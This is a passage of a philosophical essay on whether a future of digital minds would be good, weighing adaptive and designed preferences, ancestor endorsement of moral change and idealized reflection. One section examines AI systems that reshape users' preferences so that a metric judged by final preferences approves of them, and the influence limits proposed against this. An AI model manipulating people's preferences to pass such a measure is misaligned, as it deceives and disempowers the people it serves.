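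It is more plausible that familiar principles lead to unfamiliar conclusions. With enough technology, people who value pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which people who value satisfied preferences would consider a poor result. If the truth is strange in this way, people can approach it from what they already believe, and some of their motivation may carry over. That could still take a long time. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE, but the explanation could start with the secrets the priest presumably had.

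Minds might even be drawn to the truth about what is good. This could happen under what Moorhouse and MacAskill call meta-ethical hedonism, the view that goodness is a property of experiences that we can access directly, and that encountering it makes us more likely to believe the experience is good. Humans, aliens and AIs might then all come to value the same things. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is more likely than agreement among humans alone, though they are not confident in meta-ethical hedonism. They add that the best experiences may be so different from ours that most people could not have them, just as a bat can't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. The digital minds might know directly that their lives were good, but we would have to rely on their testimony.

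### What a realist can grant to approval

A realist should take the digital minds' word on some matters. Parfit loved cold showers and thought that neither he nor the people who hate them were irrational. If the digital minds report that their nameless experiences are enjoyable, they are the best witnesses available, provided they would have reported otherwise if the experiences weren't enjoyable. They are less reliable about whether their world lacks something they have never known.

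Approval may also be part of what makes a life good. A realist can hold that friendship and knowledge benefit a person only if she wants or enjoys them. On this view, people's approval is necessary for their lives to go well, but not sufficient. Forcing the members of the quiet civilisation into friendships they didn't want would do them no good, and a future that its inhabitants hated would lack something important, whatever else it contained.

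A realist can also accept Estlund's limit on what people may impose on others, and hold that this limit does not depend on anyone's attitudes either. Someone who correctly believed that the digital future was best would then have to persuade people. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about motivation, she might fail, and she would then have to let humanity choose the worse future. Street's argument gives even a realist who rejects the limit a reason for caution, because she has less reason to trust her own answer the further a question is from ordinary human life.

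## Futures whose inhabitants approve of them

Unlike people alive today, the digital minds would have spent their lives in the world they were judging. They would also be the ones to suffer if it were dull or had some other fault.

Outsiders also tend to misjudge lives unlike their own. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deaf adults who value a culture with no equivalent in the hearing world and do not wish that doctors had cured them as babies. A hearing person who pictures deafness as her own life without sound will miss most of what these adults value. People who pity the digital minds for having no families may be making a similar mistake.

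These are good reasons to let inhabitants judge, as long as their approval depends on how their lives go. But a future can be self-endorsing, meaning that its inhabitants approve of it because it shaped what they approve of. Every society does this to some extent, and hardly anyone thinks that this makes all contentment worthless. Anyone who would let inhabitants judge therefore has to say which kinds of shaping should count against their approval.

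### Wanting what you can get

The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If the fox wrongly believes that ripe grapes are sour, eating one would correct him. In the more troubling version, he stops wanting grapes. He then has no false belief to correct, and if only satisfied wants matter, he loses nothing when somebody else eats the grapes. Elster asked why we should judge what is just by whether people's wants are satisfied, when they may already have adjusted those wants to an unjust situation.

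An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to the options a person has. Elster did not object to all such preferences. A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately train herself to want less so that her desires fit the world. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes has no such plan, and his wants change without his noticing.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen worried about the same process in people who have long been poor or dominated. They may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a survey of their satisfaction would understate what they lack. Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who did not consider themselves malnourished until a government programme taught them that they were.

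Donald Bruckner argues that many of the adaptive preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A runner whose knee gives out may take up swimming and come to like it more than she ever liked running. Most people fall in love with someone they happened to meet. If adjusting to circumstances were enough to discredit a preference, most preferences would be discredited. Bruckner would judge which adaptive preferences are worth pursuing by the person's own appraisal of them. The swimmer can look back at how her tastes changed and be glad of it. The women Nussbaum met could hardly be glad of their old contentment once they understood what hunger was doing to them.

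The digital minds' indifference to families could be like the swimmer's taste. They never had the option of a human childhood, but that alone is no reason to discount their contentment.

### Wants made to order

A manufactured preference is one that somebody deliberately produced in another being, whereas nobody set out to stop the fox wanting grapes. In an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it would become very painful if you left it unsatisfied for an hour. You will also get a lifetime's supply, so you can always satisfy it in time. The injections give no pleasure.

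Suppose someone offers to make you addicted to a drug and to supply the injection you will crave each day. If satisfying more strong desires always makes a life better, you should accept, because fifty years of injections would give you 18,250 satisfied desires. Parfit thought that hardly anyone would welcome the offer, and he considered counting only people's preferences about their lives as a whole. You would probably prefer a life without the addiction, even with a reliable supply. This answer works because you had a view about your life before the addiction, but someone who creates a mind from scratch can choose that view too.

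The rulers in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* do something close to this. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) begins with the novel's Deltas, a caste who spend their lives serving the castes above them. The state shows Delta babies flowers and then gives them electric shocks, because adults who love nature would waste time they could spend in factories. It also plays recordings to sleeping children to teach them to be glad of their caste. When a grown Delta says she is happy with her life as a whole, she is telling the truth.

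Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, defends something that sounds similar. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can build a person out of flesh or metal with almost any hardwired desires. Evolution gave humans a rush of pleasure from good food and smiling babies. The machine could give someone the same rush from the smell of clean laundry or from a well-run sewage plant, since the molecules that make sewage stink are not intrinsically unpleasant.

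Petersen reaches the case of designed servants by small steps. It seems harmless to design a person who is never tempted by tobacco, or one who loves mathematics, since parents already work hard for such results by other means. The next steps are a person with a passion for curing cancer, one who likes nothing better than making other people happy, and one who wants above all to look after your children. Petersen finds no step at which the maker begins to wrong the person made. These people would have full moral standing, and they would freely do what they love.

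### Being glad afterwards

Designed servants would be glad that somebody designed them. People often base decisions on predictions of this kind. Harman was once choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She knew that if she worked, she would be glad the next day that she had, so she concluded that she should work.

Harman then applies the same reasoning to a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl conceives now, she will love the child and be glad that she did not wait. Most of us still think she should wait. Harman thinks the girl's later gladness would be entirely reasonable, because she would love a particular child who would not otherwise have existed. But she does not love that child yet, so she cannot use that love as a reason to conceive.

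Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, and expect to be in no worse a position to judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle may be right for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth does not change. But which preferences are reasonable can change as people come to love different things.

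The girl would probably also be glad if she waited, since she would love the child she had later. Waiting is still the more sensible choice, because her life would go so much better. Nor should people choose whatever would make them gladdest. Harman describes a barely coping mother of four who would be more intensely glad of a fifth child than of a prudent decision to stop, even though the fifth would leave her and her other children considerably worse off.

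Gladness was good evidence in the case of the paper because Harman would be glad to have worked for the same reason that she ought to work, namely that things would go better. She lists several circumstances that undermine such evidence. The later gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may also come from love for somebody who exists because of the choice, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. (Harman applies this to the deaf adults as well. She thinks their gladness is reasonable, but that parents should still cure a deaf baby, a claim she admits is controversial.)

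Love and identity would influence how almost any civilisation sees its past. The digital minds would love one another, and they could hardly identify with the humans who might have lived in their place. They could reasonably be glad that biological humanity died out, but we would still have no good reason to let it happen. If humanity had continued, its descendants would probably have been just as glad that it did. A person choosing her own transformation has a related problem, but the people who choose between these two futures will not be the ones who are later glad of the outcome.

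### Discounting approval that comes from manipulation

One way to improve inhabitants' approval as a test of a good future is to count only preferences with the right causal history. Bales uses Alfred Mele's example of two graduate students. Ann is industrious by nature. Beth is relaxed and doing well in her own way until the dean hypnotises her into becoming Ann's psychological twin. The two women now want the same things, but it is natural to say that only Ann governs her own life.

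The Deltas' contentment clearly fails this test. The fox passes it because nobody manipulated him, and that is awkward for anyone who shares Elster's worry. We could widen the test to exclude preferences that come from any blind process, but that would also exclude our taste for sugar, which came from evolution.

Petersen thinks that designed servants should pass. Suppose that in hundreds of millions of years natural selection has produced humans who love helping others above all else. Nobody would say that their origin makes them less free. The Person-o-Matic could produce an exact molecular duplicate of one of them today. If only the evolved helper is free, then freedom depends on how a person came into existence, even when nothing else about her differs. Petersen suspects that people who object are thinking of brainwashing, which overwrites existing desires, whereas a newly made person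 has no earlier desires to overwrite.

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue that how a being came to have its desires can still matter. Their Sun Probe is a conscious machine whose makers gave it an overwhelming desire to plunge into the Sun for the sake of science. It sets off as soon as it wakes and dies in ecstasy three days later. Second Probe grows up with loving robot parents, goes to school, tries out different values and finally chooses the same mission for the same reasons. By the time they launch, the two may differ only in their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe is more fully responsible for its choice because it had a chance to choose otherwise.

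Bales's own explanation is that a maker disrespects the agency of the being he creates by directing all its desires toward his own. He does not think that being designed is enough to impair autonomy, and he suspects that a designer could respect a new being's autonomy by caring about its flourishing and leaving it free to work out how to flourish. Petersen points to Labradors, which humans bred to enjoy fetching, and notes that a dog is better off for satisfying that desire. Bales answers that Labradors also have many desires unrelated to humans, whereas the servants he has in mind want only to serve.

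An act can be wrong without making anyone worse off, so creating such servants may be wrong even though they would not otherwise exist. Bales gives the example of a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is out of the room because he thinks she should eat something healthier. He also cites Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery, which is wrong even if the child's life is worth living.

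These are good examples of wrongs, but they mostly concern what the maker may do. The evolved helper and its duplicate would have the same thoughts and pleasures, and it is hard to believe that one life is much worse to live than the other. How a being came to exist therefore seems to matter more to whether it was permissible to make it than to how good the result is.

### Requiring certain goods

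The value question depends more directly on what the inhabitants' lives contain, so a second repair is to disregard approval of any life that lacks certain goods. Nussbaum lists capabilities that every person should have, including bodily health, play and some control over her surroundings. She asks only that people have real opportunities, so someone who chooses to fast lacks nothing on the list, unlike someone who has no food. This repair disregards the contentment of the malnourished women, who needed more to eat, but not that of a fox who goes without grapes and has other food. It also disregards the approval of the Deltas, who have food and amusements but little control over anything.

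Schwitzgebel and Garza would also require that designed servants have self-respect. Their example is a cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which recommends parts of its own body to the diners and will be horribly disappointed if they order salad. The cow can converse and plan as well as the diners can. Schwitzgebel and Garza think it fails to see that its life is worth more than the diners' meal, and they blame its creators for that failure.

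They make a subtler point with Robo-Jeeves, a butler who adopts every desire of his owner, Wooster. If Wooster irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves must too. If Wooster died, Jeeves would have to rebuild all his desires, while Wooster could mourn Jeeves's death and carry on much as before. Jeeves hardly seems to be thinking for himself about what is worth wanting.

In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) sets causal history aside and defends self-respect as a good in itself. He asks us to imagine making the cow recognise its own worth while changing as little else as possible. He thinks this change would make the world better, but admits that the argument has no force for people who do not share the intuition. He expects classical utilitarians to disagree, since a world full of delighted servants would contain much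 pleasure and very little suffering.

Petersen's laundry enthusiast is a harder case than the cow or the butler. If she loves folding sheets for its own sake, she need not think that anyone matters more than she does. Bales accepts that his argument about the content of a servant's desires applies to minds that want to serve, not to minds that simply want to do laundry. For minds of the second kind, he relies on the reasons someone had for making them. Sun Probe is similar, and Schwitzgebel and Garza find it the most difficult of their cases, because a human scientist might reasonably think the discoveries worth dying for. A requirement of self-respect therefore rules out servility but still permits some very strange passions.

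The verdict depends heavily on who writes the list. Nussbaum wrote hers for human beings, and the digital minds would object if we condemned their world because they have no bodies to keep healthy. A shorter list might be fairer to them. But if we use any list to overrule contented people, we rely on a good that does not depend on their approval. Adding a list therefore does little to help someone who turned to the inhabitants because she doubted that we could identify such goods.

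### Telling people where their preferences came from

A third repair leaves the decision to the inhabitants, whose preferences count if they would keep them after learning how they got them. Bruckner's test is roughly of this kind. It suits the fox well, because he could learn that he stopped wanting grapes only when he couldn't reach them. If he then wants them again, we should not have taken his indifference at face value. If he still doesn't want them and says he likes figs now, his indifference no longer seems worrying.

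Some of Huxley's characters would fail the test. Bernard Marx, a discontented member of the top caste who himself works on sleep-teaching, wonders what he would be like if his conditioning had not enslaved him. A Delta is less likely to ask. The state has also stunted her intelligence, so she might not understand an explanation of her conditioning. Even if she did, she might still hate flowers, just as someone can know why they fear dogs and still fear them.

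Designed servants might easily approve of their own desires on reflection. Sun Probe, for example, knows exactly how it was made and is delighted. Petersen points out that anything we would call a person can reflect on its desires and sometimes resist them, as Gandhi resisted hunger, and he sees no reason why a designed person should be worse at this. But Street's point about evolution applies here too, since people can test their values only against other values they hold. A designer who anticipates this reflection can give a servant both a preference and the values that will lead it to approve of that preference.

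Schwitzgebel and Garza propose a Value-Openness Design Policy, under which a mind with a human-like capacity to reflect on its values should get enough time and experience to explore other values and possibly change its own. They admit that such minds might be less useful to us and more dangerous, and say that it may be wiser never to create them.

Letting digital minds grow up among several ways of life and leave the one they started in seems the most promising of the repairs, because it gives them a chance to disapprove. We learn something if most of them then stay. If none of them has left or complained in a thousand years, we should wonder whether they could. A designer would still choose each mind's starting temperament, so even a very open upbringing would not make its final values entirely its own.

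### Measuring approval at the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a formal version of later approval. They are concerned with AI systems that change what their users want, as when a recommender that maximises immediate enjoyment shortens people's attention spans. Their model follows a person and an AI system from step 0 to step *T*. The person's preferences at step *t* are θ(*t*), and τ is the whole history of what happened, including how those preferences changed. One of their conditions for an acceptable policy is

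D(τ; θ(*T*)) ≤ ε.

Here D is the person's dissatisfaction with the whole history, judged by her final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the policy is allowed to cause. The definition uses final preferences because people often regret what they wanted in the moment and later approve of things that felt like sacrifices at the time.

The weakness is easy to see with some invented scores out of 10. Suppose one policy leaves people's preferences alone, and another reshapes them.

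| Policy | Score by initial preferences | Score by final preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves preferences alone | 6 | 6 |
| Reshapes preferences | 2 | 9 |

Measured as the shortfall from 10, dissatisfaction ends at 4 under the first policy and 1 under the second. If ε is 3, only the second policy is acceptable, even though people would have hated it at the start. Averaging the two columns would favour the first policy, by 6 to 5.5, but a manipulator who achieved scores of 3 and 10 would win again, with 6.5.

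Kanwal and Tran guard against this by adding other conditions, the most important of which limits influence. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at step *t* between the preferences people are expected to have under the policy and those expected under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Δ(*t*) must never exceed a fixed maximum, and its sum over all steps must stay within a budget. A policy that moved people's preferences far enough to turn a 2 into a 9 would probably break one of these limits.

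Over a thousand years, the sum produces odd results. A lasting shift of 0.1 adds 100 units if each step is a year, while a shift of 2 that wears off after ten years adds only 20. The calculation also requires knowing how preferences would have developed under the baseline, and nobody knows what humanity would value by the year 3000 if left alone. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary. In education, for example, it might be what a human tutor would have done. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. The programme that taught Nussbaum's women about malnutrition would have used up some of the budget.

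Three further conditions offer limited protection against thorough conditioning. The first is that a policy must not make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate, but an electric shock can make a baby hate flowers without anyone telling it anything false. The second is that a policy must limit conflict among a person's passing wants, goals, identities and values, but a well-conditioned Delta has less inner conflict than most of us. The third, that a system should preserve people's options when it is unsure what they want, is closer to Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy and would protect people more.

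None of these conditions works well for minds created from scratch. If a mind already loves serving at step 0, its life may score 9 by both its initial and its final preferences, and the policy that governs it afterwards need not influence it. The designer shaped its preferences before it existed, when the formulas had no preferences to measure.

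## Whether past generations would have endorsed today's morals

The changes that produced the modern world also produced our opinion of it, even though nobody designed us to approve. People who lived before those changes are more independent judges. The ancestor test is whether they would have endorsed the moral changes that led to the present. Their position relative to us is roughly like ours relative to people in the year 3000, so if they would have misjudged us, we may be misjudging the digital future too.

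We could describe a moral change to somebody from an earlier century and ask for her immediate reaction. Or we could first give her the relevant facts and the arguments that later persuaded people. Nobody can run either test, so the answers below are educated guesses.

| Change | On first hearing | After the facts and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | Masters object, while many enslaved people welcome it | Some masters accept it, but not those who value the hierarchy itself |
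| Religious toleration | Most persecutors object | Those who feared civil war may accept it, but not those who feared for souls |
| Decline of honour and extended-family duties | Most people object | Most people still object |
| Smaller families | Most people object | Opinion divides |
| Factory farming | Many people welcome the cheap meat | Many people recoil |

Anyone who says that "the Romans" would have rejected abolition is considering only the masters. An enslaved Roman would have wanted her own freedom, even if she could not imagine a world without slaves. It is harder to predict how far the masters would have changed their views. *Don't Be An Asch-Hole* (2014), a blog post, imagines bringing a pro-slavery Southerner to live for a few years in a society without slaves. He would learn few new facts, since everyone in his day already knew how clever Frederick Douglass was, but it is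 hard to believe that he would stay pro-slavery for long. He might come to see the force of arguments he had ignored, or he might only be conforming to his new neighbours. If he returned home and soon defended slavery again, conformity would be the likelier explanation. A fair experiment would also send an abolitionist to live among slaveholders, to see whether she adopted their opinion just as easily.

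A sixteenth-century magistrate who burned heretics because he feared civil war might reconsider if he learned that Catholics and Protestants now live peacefully on the same street. If he feared instead that heresy would send his neighbours to hell, nothing discovered since would remove that fear, and he might think we had let people be damned for the sake of peace. A farmer's wife in 1700 who pitied couples with one child might stop pitying them when she heard that nearly all children now survive. She would be less likely to change her mind if she thought that God had commanded large families.

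With factory farming, learning more facts could instead turn approval into disapproval. A peasant who rarely ate meat would be delighted that most people in rich countries can afford chicken every day. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in their Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* that factory farms did not exist in 1900, and that people now slaughter some 200 million chickens a day. If the peasant saw how factory-farmed chickens live, she might well be appalled, and she might be right to be.

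### Giving benefits and replacing values

The researcher Stuart Armstrong explains why the answers differ so much. He thinks most clear examples of moral progress consist of treating previously mistreated people better. He also thinks almost everyone in history would have agreed that it would be better for someone not to be a slave if freedom would benefit him without any loss to society. Defenders of slavery therefore had to claim that some people were better off enslaved, which was nearly always false, or that the benefits to others were large enough to justify it.

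Other changes only replaced one value with another. An ancestor might ask why we don't see our second cousins every fortnight, and why we gossip about celebrities instead of neighbours. She might concede that our courts are fairer and more efficient than duels and feuds, but still ask why we had to become so meek. Cultures also balance pride against humility, or honesty against tact, in different ways, and Armstrong sees no sign that these balances are improving. He expects people to go on finding ways to benefit one another, but he also expects the values that only replace one another to change further from ours.

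Armstrong's question about slavery gets such wide agreement partly because it assumes that nobody loses anything, whereas a slaveholder would have lost his slaves. Some defenders of slavery also valued inequality for its own sake. In 1860 William Harris, whom Mississippi sent to urge Georgia to secede, said that his state would rather see its white people dead than living as the equals of black people. Correcting Harris's beliefs about who benefited from slavery would not have been enough to change his mind. The distinction is still useful, because an abolitionist can argue from a person's admission that freedom is good for the slave. Someone trying to persuade a duellist to care less about his honour has no similar admission to argue from.

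The digital future contains both kinds of change. If its minds suffer less than we do, an informed person today could recognise that as a benefit. The disappearance of families looks more like the decline of honour, and many of us might oppose it just as strongly even if we knew more.

### What a rejection can show

Many of our ancestors would have rejected abolition and toleration, which most people now consider great improvements. If a generation's rejection were enough to make a future bad, abolition would have been bad. So our rejection of the digital future does not show that it would be bad.

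This argument is sound as far as it goes, but people often take it to show that present rejection counts for nothing. Whether a rejection is evidence depends on whether people reject bad changes more often than good ones. Suppose that, on first hearing, they reject 90% of bad changes and 60% of good ones, and that before asking them we think a change equally likely to be good or bad. Once they have rejected it, the probability that it is bad is

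0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If learning the facts led them to reject only 30% of good changes, and the other figure stayed the same, the same calculation would give 75%. Their rejection would be worthless as evidence only if they rejected good and bad changes equally often.

Nobody knows how often past generations would have endorsed later moral changes, and the usual examples are a poor guide because they tend to be changes that succeeded and that we now applaud. A fair sample would also include changes that our ancestors would have been right to reject. A discussion of moral retrogression on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, offers the trans-Atlantic slave trade, the Holocaust and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao as candidates. These were new evils rather than remnants of an older, crueller age, and someone from a century earlier who objected to them on first hearing would have been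 correct.

The argument also assumes that abolition and toleration really were improvements, which a person who thinks that values merely change can deny.

### An arc or a random walk

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, suggests how historians might find out whether values improve or merely change. He imagines 26 values and gives each society a position between −1 and +1 on each one. One society might be at +0.8 on racial equality and another at −0.3. On the random-walk theory, these positions shift by chance, and each society approves of wherever it has ended up. On the arc-of-history theory, societies tend to move slowly towards the best position on each value, with reversals along the way.

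The theories predict different patterns in history. If the best position for a value is +0.8, the arc theory implies that societies near +0.8 will usually stay there and tend to return if they leave. A society that starts at −0.6 should drift upwards over the centuries. On the random-walk theory, no position should be hard to leave, and a trend in one culture should not help predict trends in others. A historian could therefore check whether societies that adopt democracy or reject the worst kinds of racism tend to keep those values, and whether sexual purity norms have relaxed in many cultures or only alternately relaxed and tightened.

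One culture's history would not be enough to establish a real trend, because chance alone can produce long ones. If each value is equally likely to rise or fall in any century, it has a 1 in 16 chance of moving in the same direction for five centuries in a row. Of 26 values, one or two would probably do so. The chance that a given value would move in the same direction for five centuries in all of three unconnected cultures is only 1 in 16,384. But unconnected cultures are hard to find, since societies have traded with, conquered and copied one another for most of recorded history.

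Even a clear trend would not show that values were moving towards the truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that views on slavery, women and democracy have changed in a direction they like, and that even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. But they suggest explanations that don't involve moral insight. Liberal values may have spread because of who happened to industrialise first and who won the Second World War and the Cold War. These values may also suit industrial economies, in which case they could lose their advantage when human labour no longer has economic value. Or countries may conform to trade and avoid war. Similarly, in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

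*Predicting Future Morality*, an online discussion, reports that the economist Robin Hanson also prefers to explain recent moral change by changed circumstances. It gives the sexual revolution after the contraceptive pill as a likely example. If he is right, the informed test may require more than giving an ancestor our arguments. A woman in 1800 who heard every modern argument about sex but still faced the dangers of pregnancy might reasonably keep her old opinion.

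### Why progress is easy to overrate

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that we are products of the process that led to modern values, so it is no surprise that we prefer them to older ones. Moral regress is also harder to notice than progress, because anyone who thinks society has lost a valuable norm usually has to defend a view that is now unpopular or taboo. By utilitarian standards, the growth of mass imprisonment and factory farming may have cancelled out some of the gains people celebrate, and an ancestor who saw both might be puzzled by our confidence in modern morals.

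Past moral progress could be real and still be weak evidence about the future. Many reforms happened because the people who were suffering protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens cannot do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. If progress depends on victims speaking up, it may stop when the only victims left are those who cannot.

The philosopher Hanno Sauer is more hopeful. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), he argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement, although no law guarantees it and there is no final state of perfection. As societies grow, they tend to let more people share in the benefits of cooperation. Science undermines prejudices about groups, social movements demand equality, and people who try new ways of living show others that an oppressive norm is unnecessary. Institutions then preserve the gains, so later generations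 do not have to start again.

Sauer thinks none of this requires moral facts that are independent of our minds. Realists often say that such facts explain why cultures that once disagreed have come to agree. Sauer replies that the evidence points to broad moral agreement across cultures and periods, so there is no convergence to explain. Such agreement would help the informed ancestor test, since an ancestor who shared our basic values might accept many of our conclusions once she had the facts. It is less clear that the agreement extends to honour, or to whether families must continue.

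He compares moral norms to headlights, which let a driver complete a journey although she can see only a short way ahead. In the same way, people can improve society without knowing what an ideal one would look like. But each step towards the digital future might look like an improvement to the people taking it, and their grandparents might still have good reason to dislike where it led.

Hanson worries about this. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he remarks that old people expect new houses and gadgets but are shocked that even their culture's deepest values have changed. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on his argument, quotes his view that humanity owes its success to natural selection among behaviours that people copy from each other. Selection needs enough variety and pressure to keep up with changes in the environment and with a culture's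 own drift. If only a few large cultures exist and they hardly ever fail, harmful values can spread with little to remove them.

Low birth rates are an obvious candidate for such a value. One forecast based on them is that the Amish and Mennonites, who have many children, will dominate within two centuries. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* doubts this because much can happen in 50 or 100 years and the Amish may become more liberal as their numbers grow.

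A more serious difficulty is that "maladaptive" does not mean "bad". Conquest and slavery may have helped some societies to expand, and a value can be admirable even if the people who hold it have fewer descendants. The couples in the original story choose to have no children, which is about as maladaptive as a choice can be, but whether it is a bad choice depends on what was lost and on what the digital minds' lives are like. Hanson's argument is better at undermining confidence in the process that produced our new values. If nothing has tested those values, we have no reason to think them better than our ancestors' just because they are new.

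### The errors we may be making now

Almost every society has been confident in its values, and we now think almost every one was badly wrong about something. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, infers that we are probably making some dreadful mistake too. He finds it hard to believe that ours is the first generation to get everything right, when our parents plainly did not. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. They recognized the moral progress they had made but not how much they still had to make, and Williams thinks we are in the same position.

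He also has an argument that doesn't depend on history. There are many ways to go catastrophically wrong, including in how we treat animals, prisoners and the distant poor. Suppose we are 95% confident about each of 15 independent issues. The probability that we are right about all of them is then

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%,

so it is more likely than not that we are wrong about at least one.

The result depends heavily on how the errors are related. If a single bad habit of thought made us wrong about either all 15 or none, the chance of any error would be only 5%. If no two errors could occur together, it would be 75%. Williams thinks his figure is conservative, partly because some errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. He also thinks the full list is longer and many risks exceed 5%. His view seems plausible, though a shared failure to notice suffering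 in creatures unlike us could produce several errors at once.

Williams writes for moral realists and assumes that a whole society can be wrong without knowing it. Someone who accepts the random-walk theory would also expect people in 2300 to condemn us, but only because moral views will have drifted by then. We could not tell from their condemnation alone whether Williams was right. Still, anyone who thinks slavery was a mistake, and not just a different taste, should expect to be wrong about some of what she approves of today.

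### What the old think of the young

The ancestor test relies on imagination because the ancestors are dead, but surveys have recorded what older people think of the changes they have lived through. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said morality had got worse, and they were no more likely to say so in later decades than in earlier ones. Surveys of 354,120 people in 59 other countries gave a similar result.

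To test whether morals had declined as people believed, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at 107 survey questions that asked Americans about current behaviour, such as whether they had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. Over four million people answered these questions between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers. Mastroianni and Gilbert conclude that the decline is an illusion. They suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers today, while their memories of past wrongs fade.

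If that is the cause, people should see little decline in periods they cannot remember. In one study, 387 Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a seven-point scale. Their average rating was 5.05 for forty years before their birth, 5.14 for twenty years before it and 5.13 for the year they were born. It then fell to 4.96 for the year they turned 20, and to 4.27 for 2021. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) repeated the study with 533 people and found the same pattern. People of very different ages thus placed the start of the decline at around the time they were born.

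A blog post, *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, disputes the evidence that behaviour has stayed the same. Most of the questions about current behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015. In one of the few long series, the share of Americans who think most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% in fifty years. The original study's statistics make this fall look negligible, because answers to a yes-or-no question vary so much within a single year that even a steady 15-point fall explains only about 0.8% of the variation. The criticism seems right, so the claim that behaviour has not worsened is less secure than the finding that people nearly always think it has.

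The post also offers a different explanation of the pattern, which is that perhaps people learn the morality of their childhood and then watch society stop trying to live up to it. An American born in 1940 who valued churchgoing and chastity would have seen church membership fall from 75% to 50% by 2020, while premarital sex rose from 20% to 75%. She would be right that the country had declined by the standards of 1940. The Roman historian Livy, whose complaints Mastroianni and Gilbert quote as an early example of the illusion, admired ancestors whose law reportedly let a husband kill his wife for drinking. On this explanation, each generation judges its grandchildren by the morals of its own childhood, and so finds that they fail the ancestor test.

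This probably accounts for some answers about "moral values", but it fits the ratings of kindness and honesty less well. If people judged every period by the standards of their birth year, they should also rate the decades before it lower. The post cites the slightly lower rating for forty years before birth as a sign of this, but the difference was not statistically significant, and in the replication the ratings for the two earlier periods were practically equivalent. People may know too little about those decades to find fault with them.

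On either explanation, a general complaint that people are getting worse is poor evidence that they are, because nearly every generation makes it. In the earlier calculation, this means that people reject good and bad changes at almost the same rate. They do better with more specific questions. In the American surveys, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and about half said the same of disabled people and of gay people. Armstrong thinks an informed ancestor could accept changes of this kind, in which people who were treated badly are treated better.

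If an old woman in the year 2400 said that the young had lost all decency, we would therefore learn very little from her about whether the transition to a digital future had been good. A more specific complaint, such as that nobody visited her sister in her last illness and that nobody visits the dying any more, would be worth investigating.

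## Whether reflection leads different people to one answer

If the old woman and her grandchildren looked into each of her complaints and heard all the arguments, they might agree. Idealized endorsement gives a single verdict on the digital future only if people reach roughly the same conclusion after reflection. Michael Smith expects that they would. But even one person's reflection could lead to more than one conclusion.

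### One person and three futures

Suppose a woman compares three futures. The crowded future contains trillions of simple, happy digital minds. The rich future contains far fewer digital minds, but they have deep friendships and make great art. In the human future, biological humanity continues. She finds it too hard to think about all three at once, so she judges them in pairs.

She prefers the crowded future to the rich one because so many more beings are happy in it. She prefers the rich future to the human one because its minds have more of what she most admires in human life, and insisting on biology then seems petty to her. But she prefers the human future to the crowded one, because she would not give up humanity for any quantity of simple pleasure. A different concern comes to mind in each comparison, and none of her preferences depends on a factual mistake.

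If she compares two futures and then sets the winner against the one she left out, the result depends on where she starts.

| First comparison | Winner | Next opponent | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded or rich | Crowded | Human | Human |
| Rich or human | Rich | Crowded | Crowded |
| Human or crowded | Human | Rich | Rich |

Whichever future she leaves out of the first comparison wins.

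Each of the three groups whose majority votes went in a circle was consistent, but this woman's own preferences are inconsistent, and she can correct them in three ways. If she reverses her preference for the crowded future over the rich one, the rich future ranks first. If she reverses her preference for the rich future over the human one, the human future ranks first. If she reverses her preference for the human future over the crowded one, the crowded future ranks first.

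A woman whose preferences conflict could reverse the weakest one. Or she could keep the preferences that fit the simplest principle, however weakly she holds them. Each policy belongs to a different reflection procedure, a specified way of getting from a person's present values to idealized ones. Her idealized values are therefore indefinite until someone chooses a procedure for her.

### A self the size of a galaxy

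The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that this problem affects idealized endorsement quite generally. His own best guess had been roughly that such endorsement makes things valuable.

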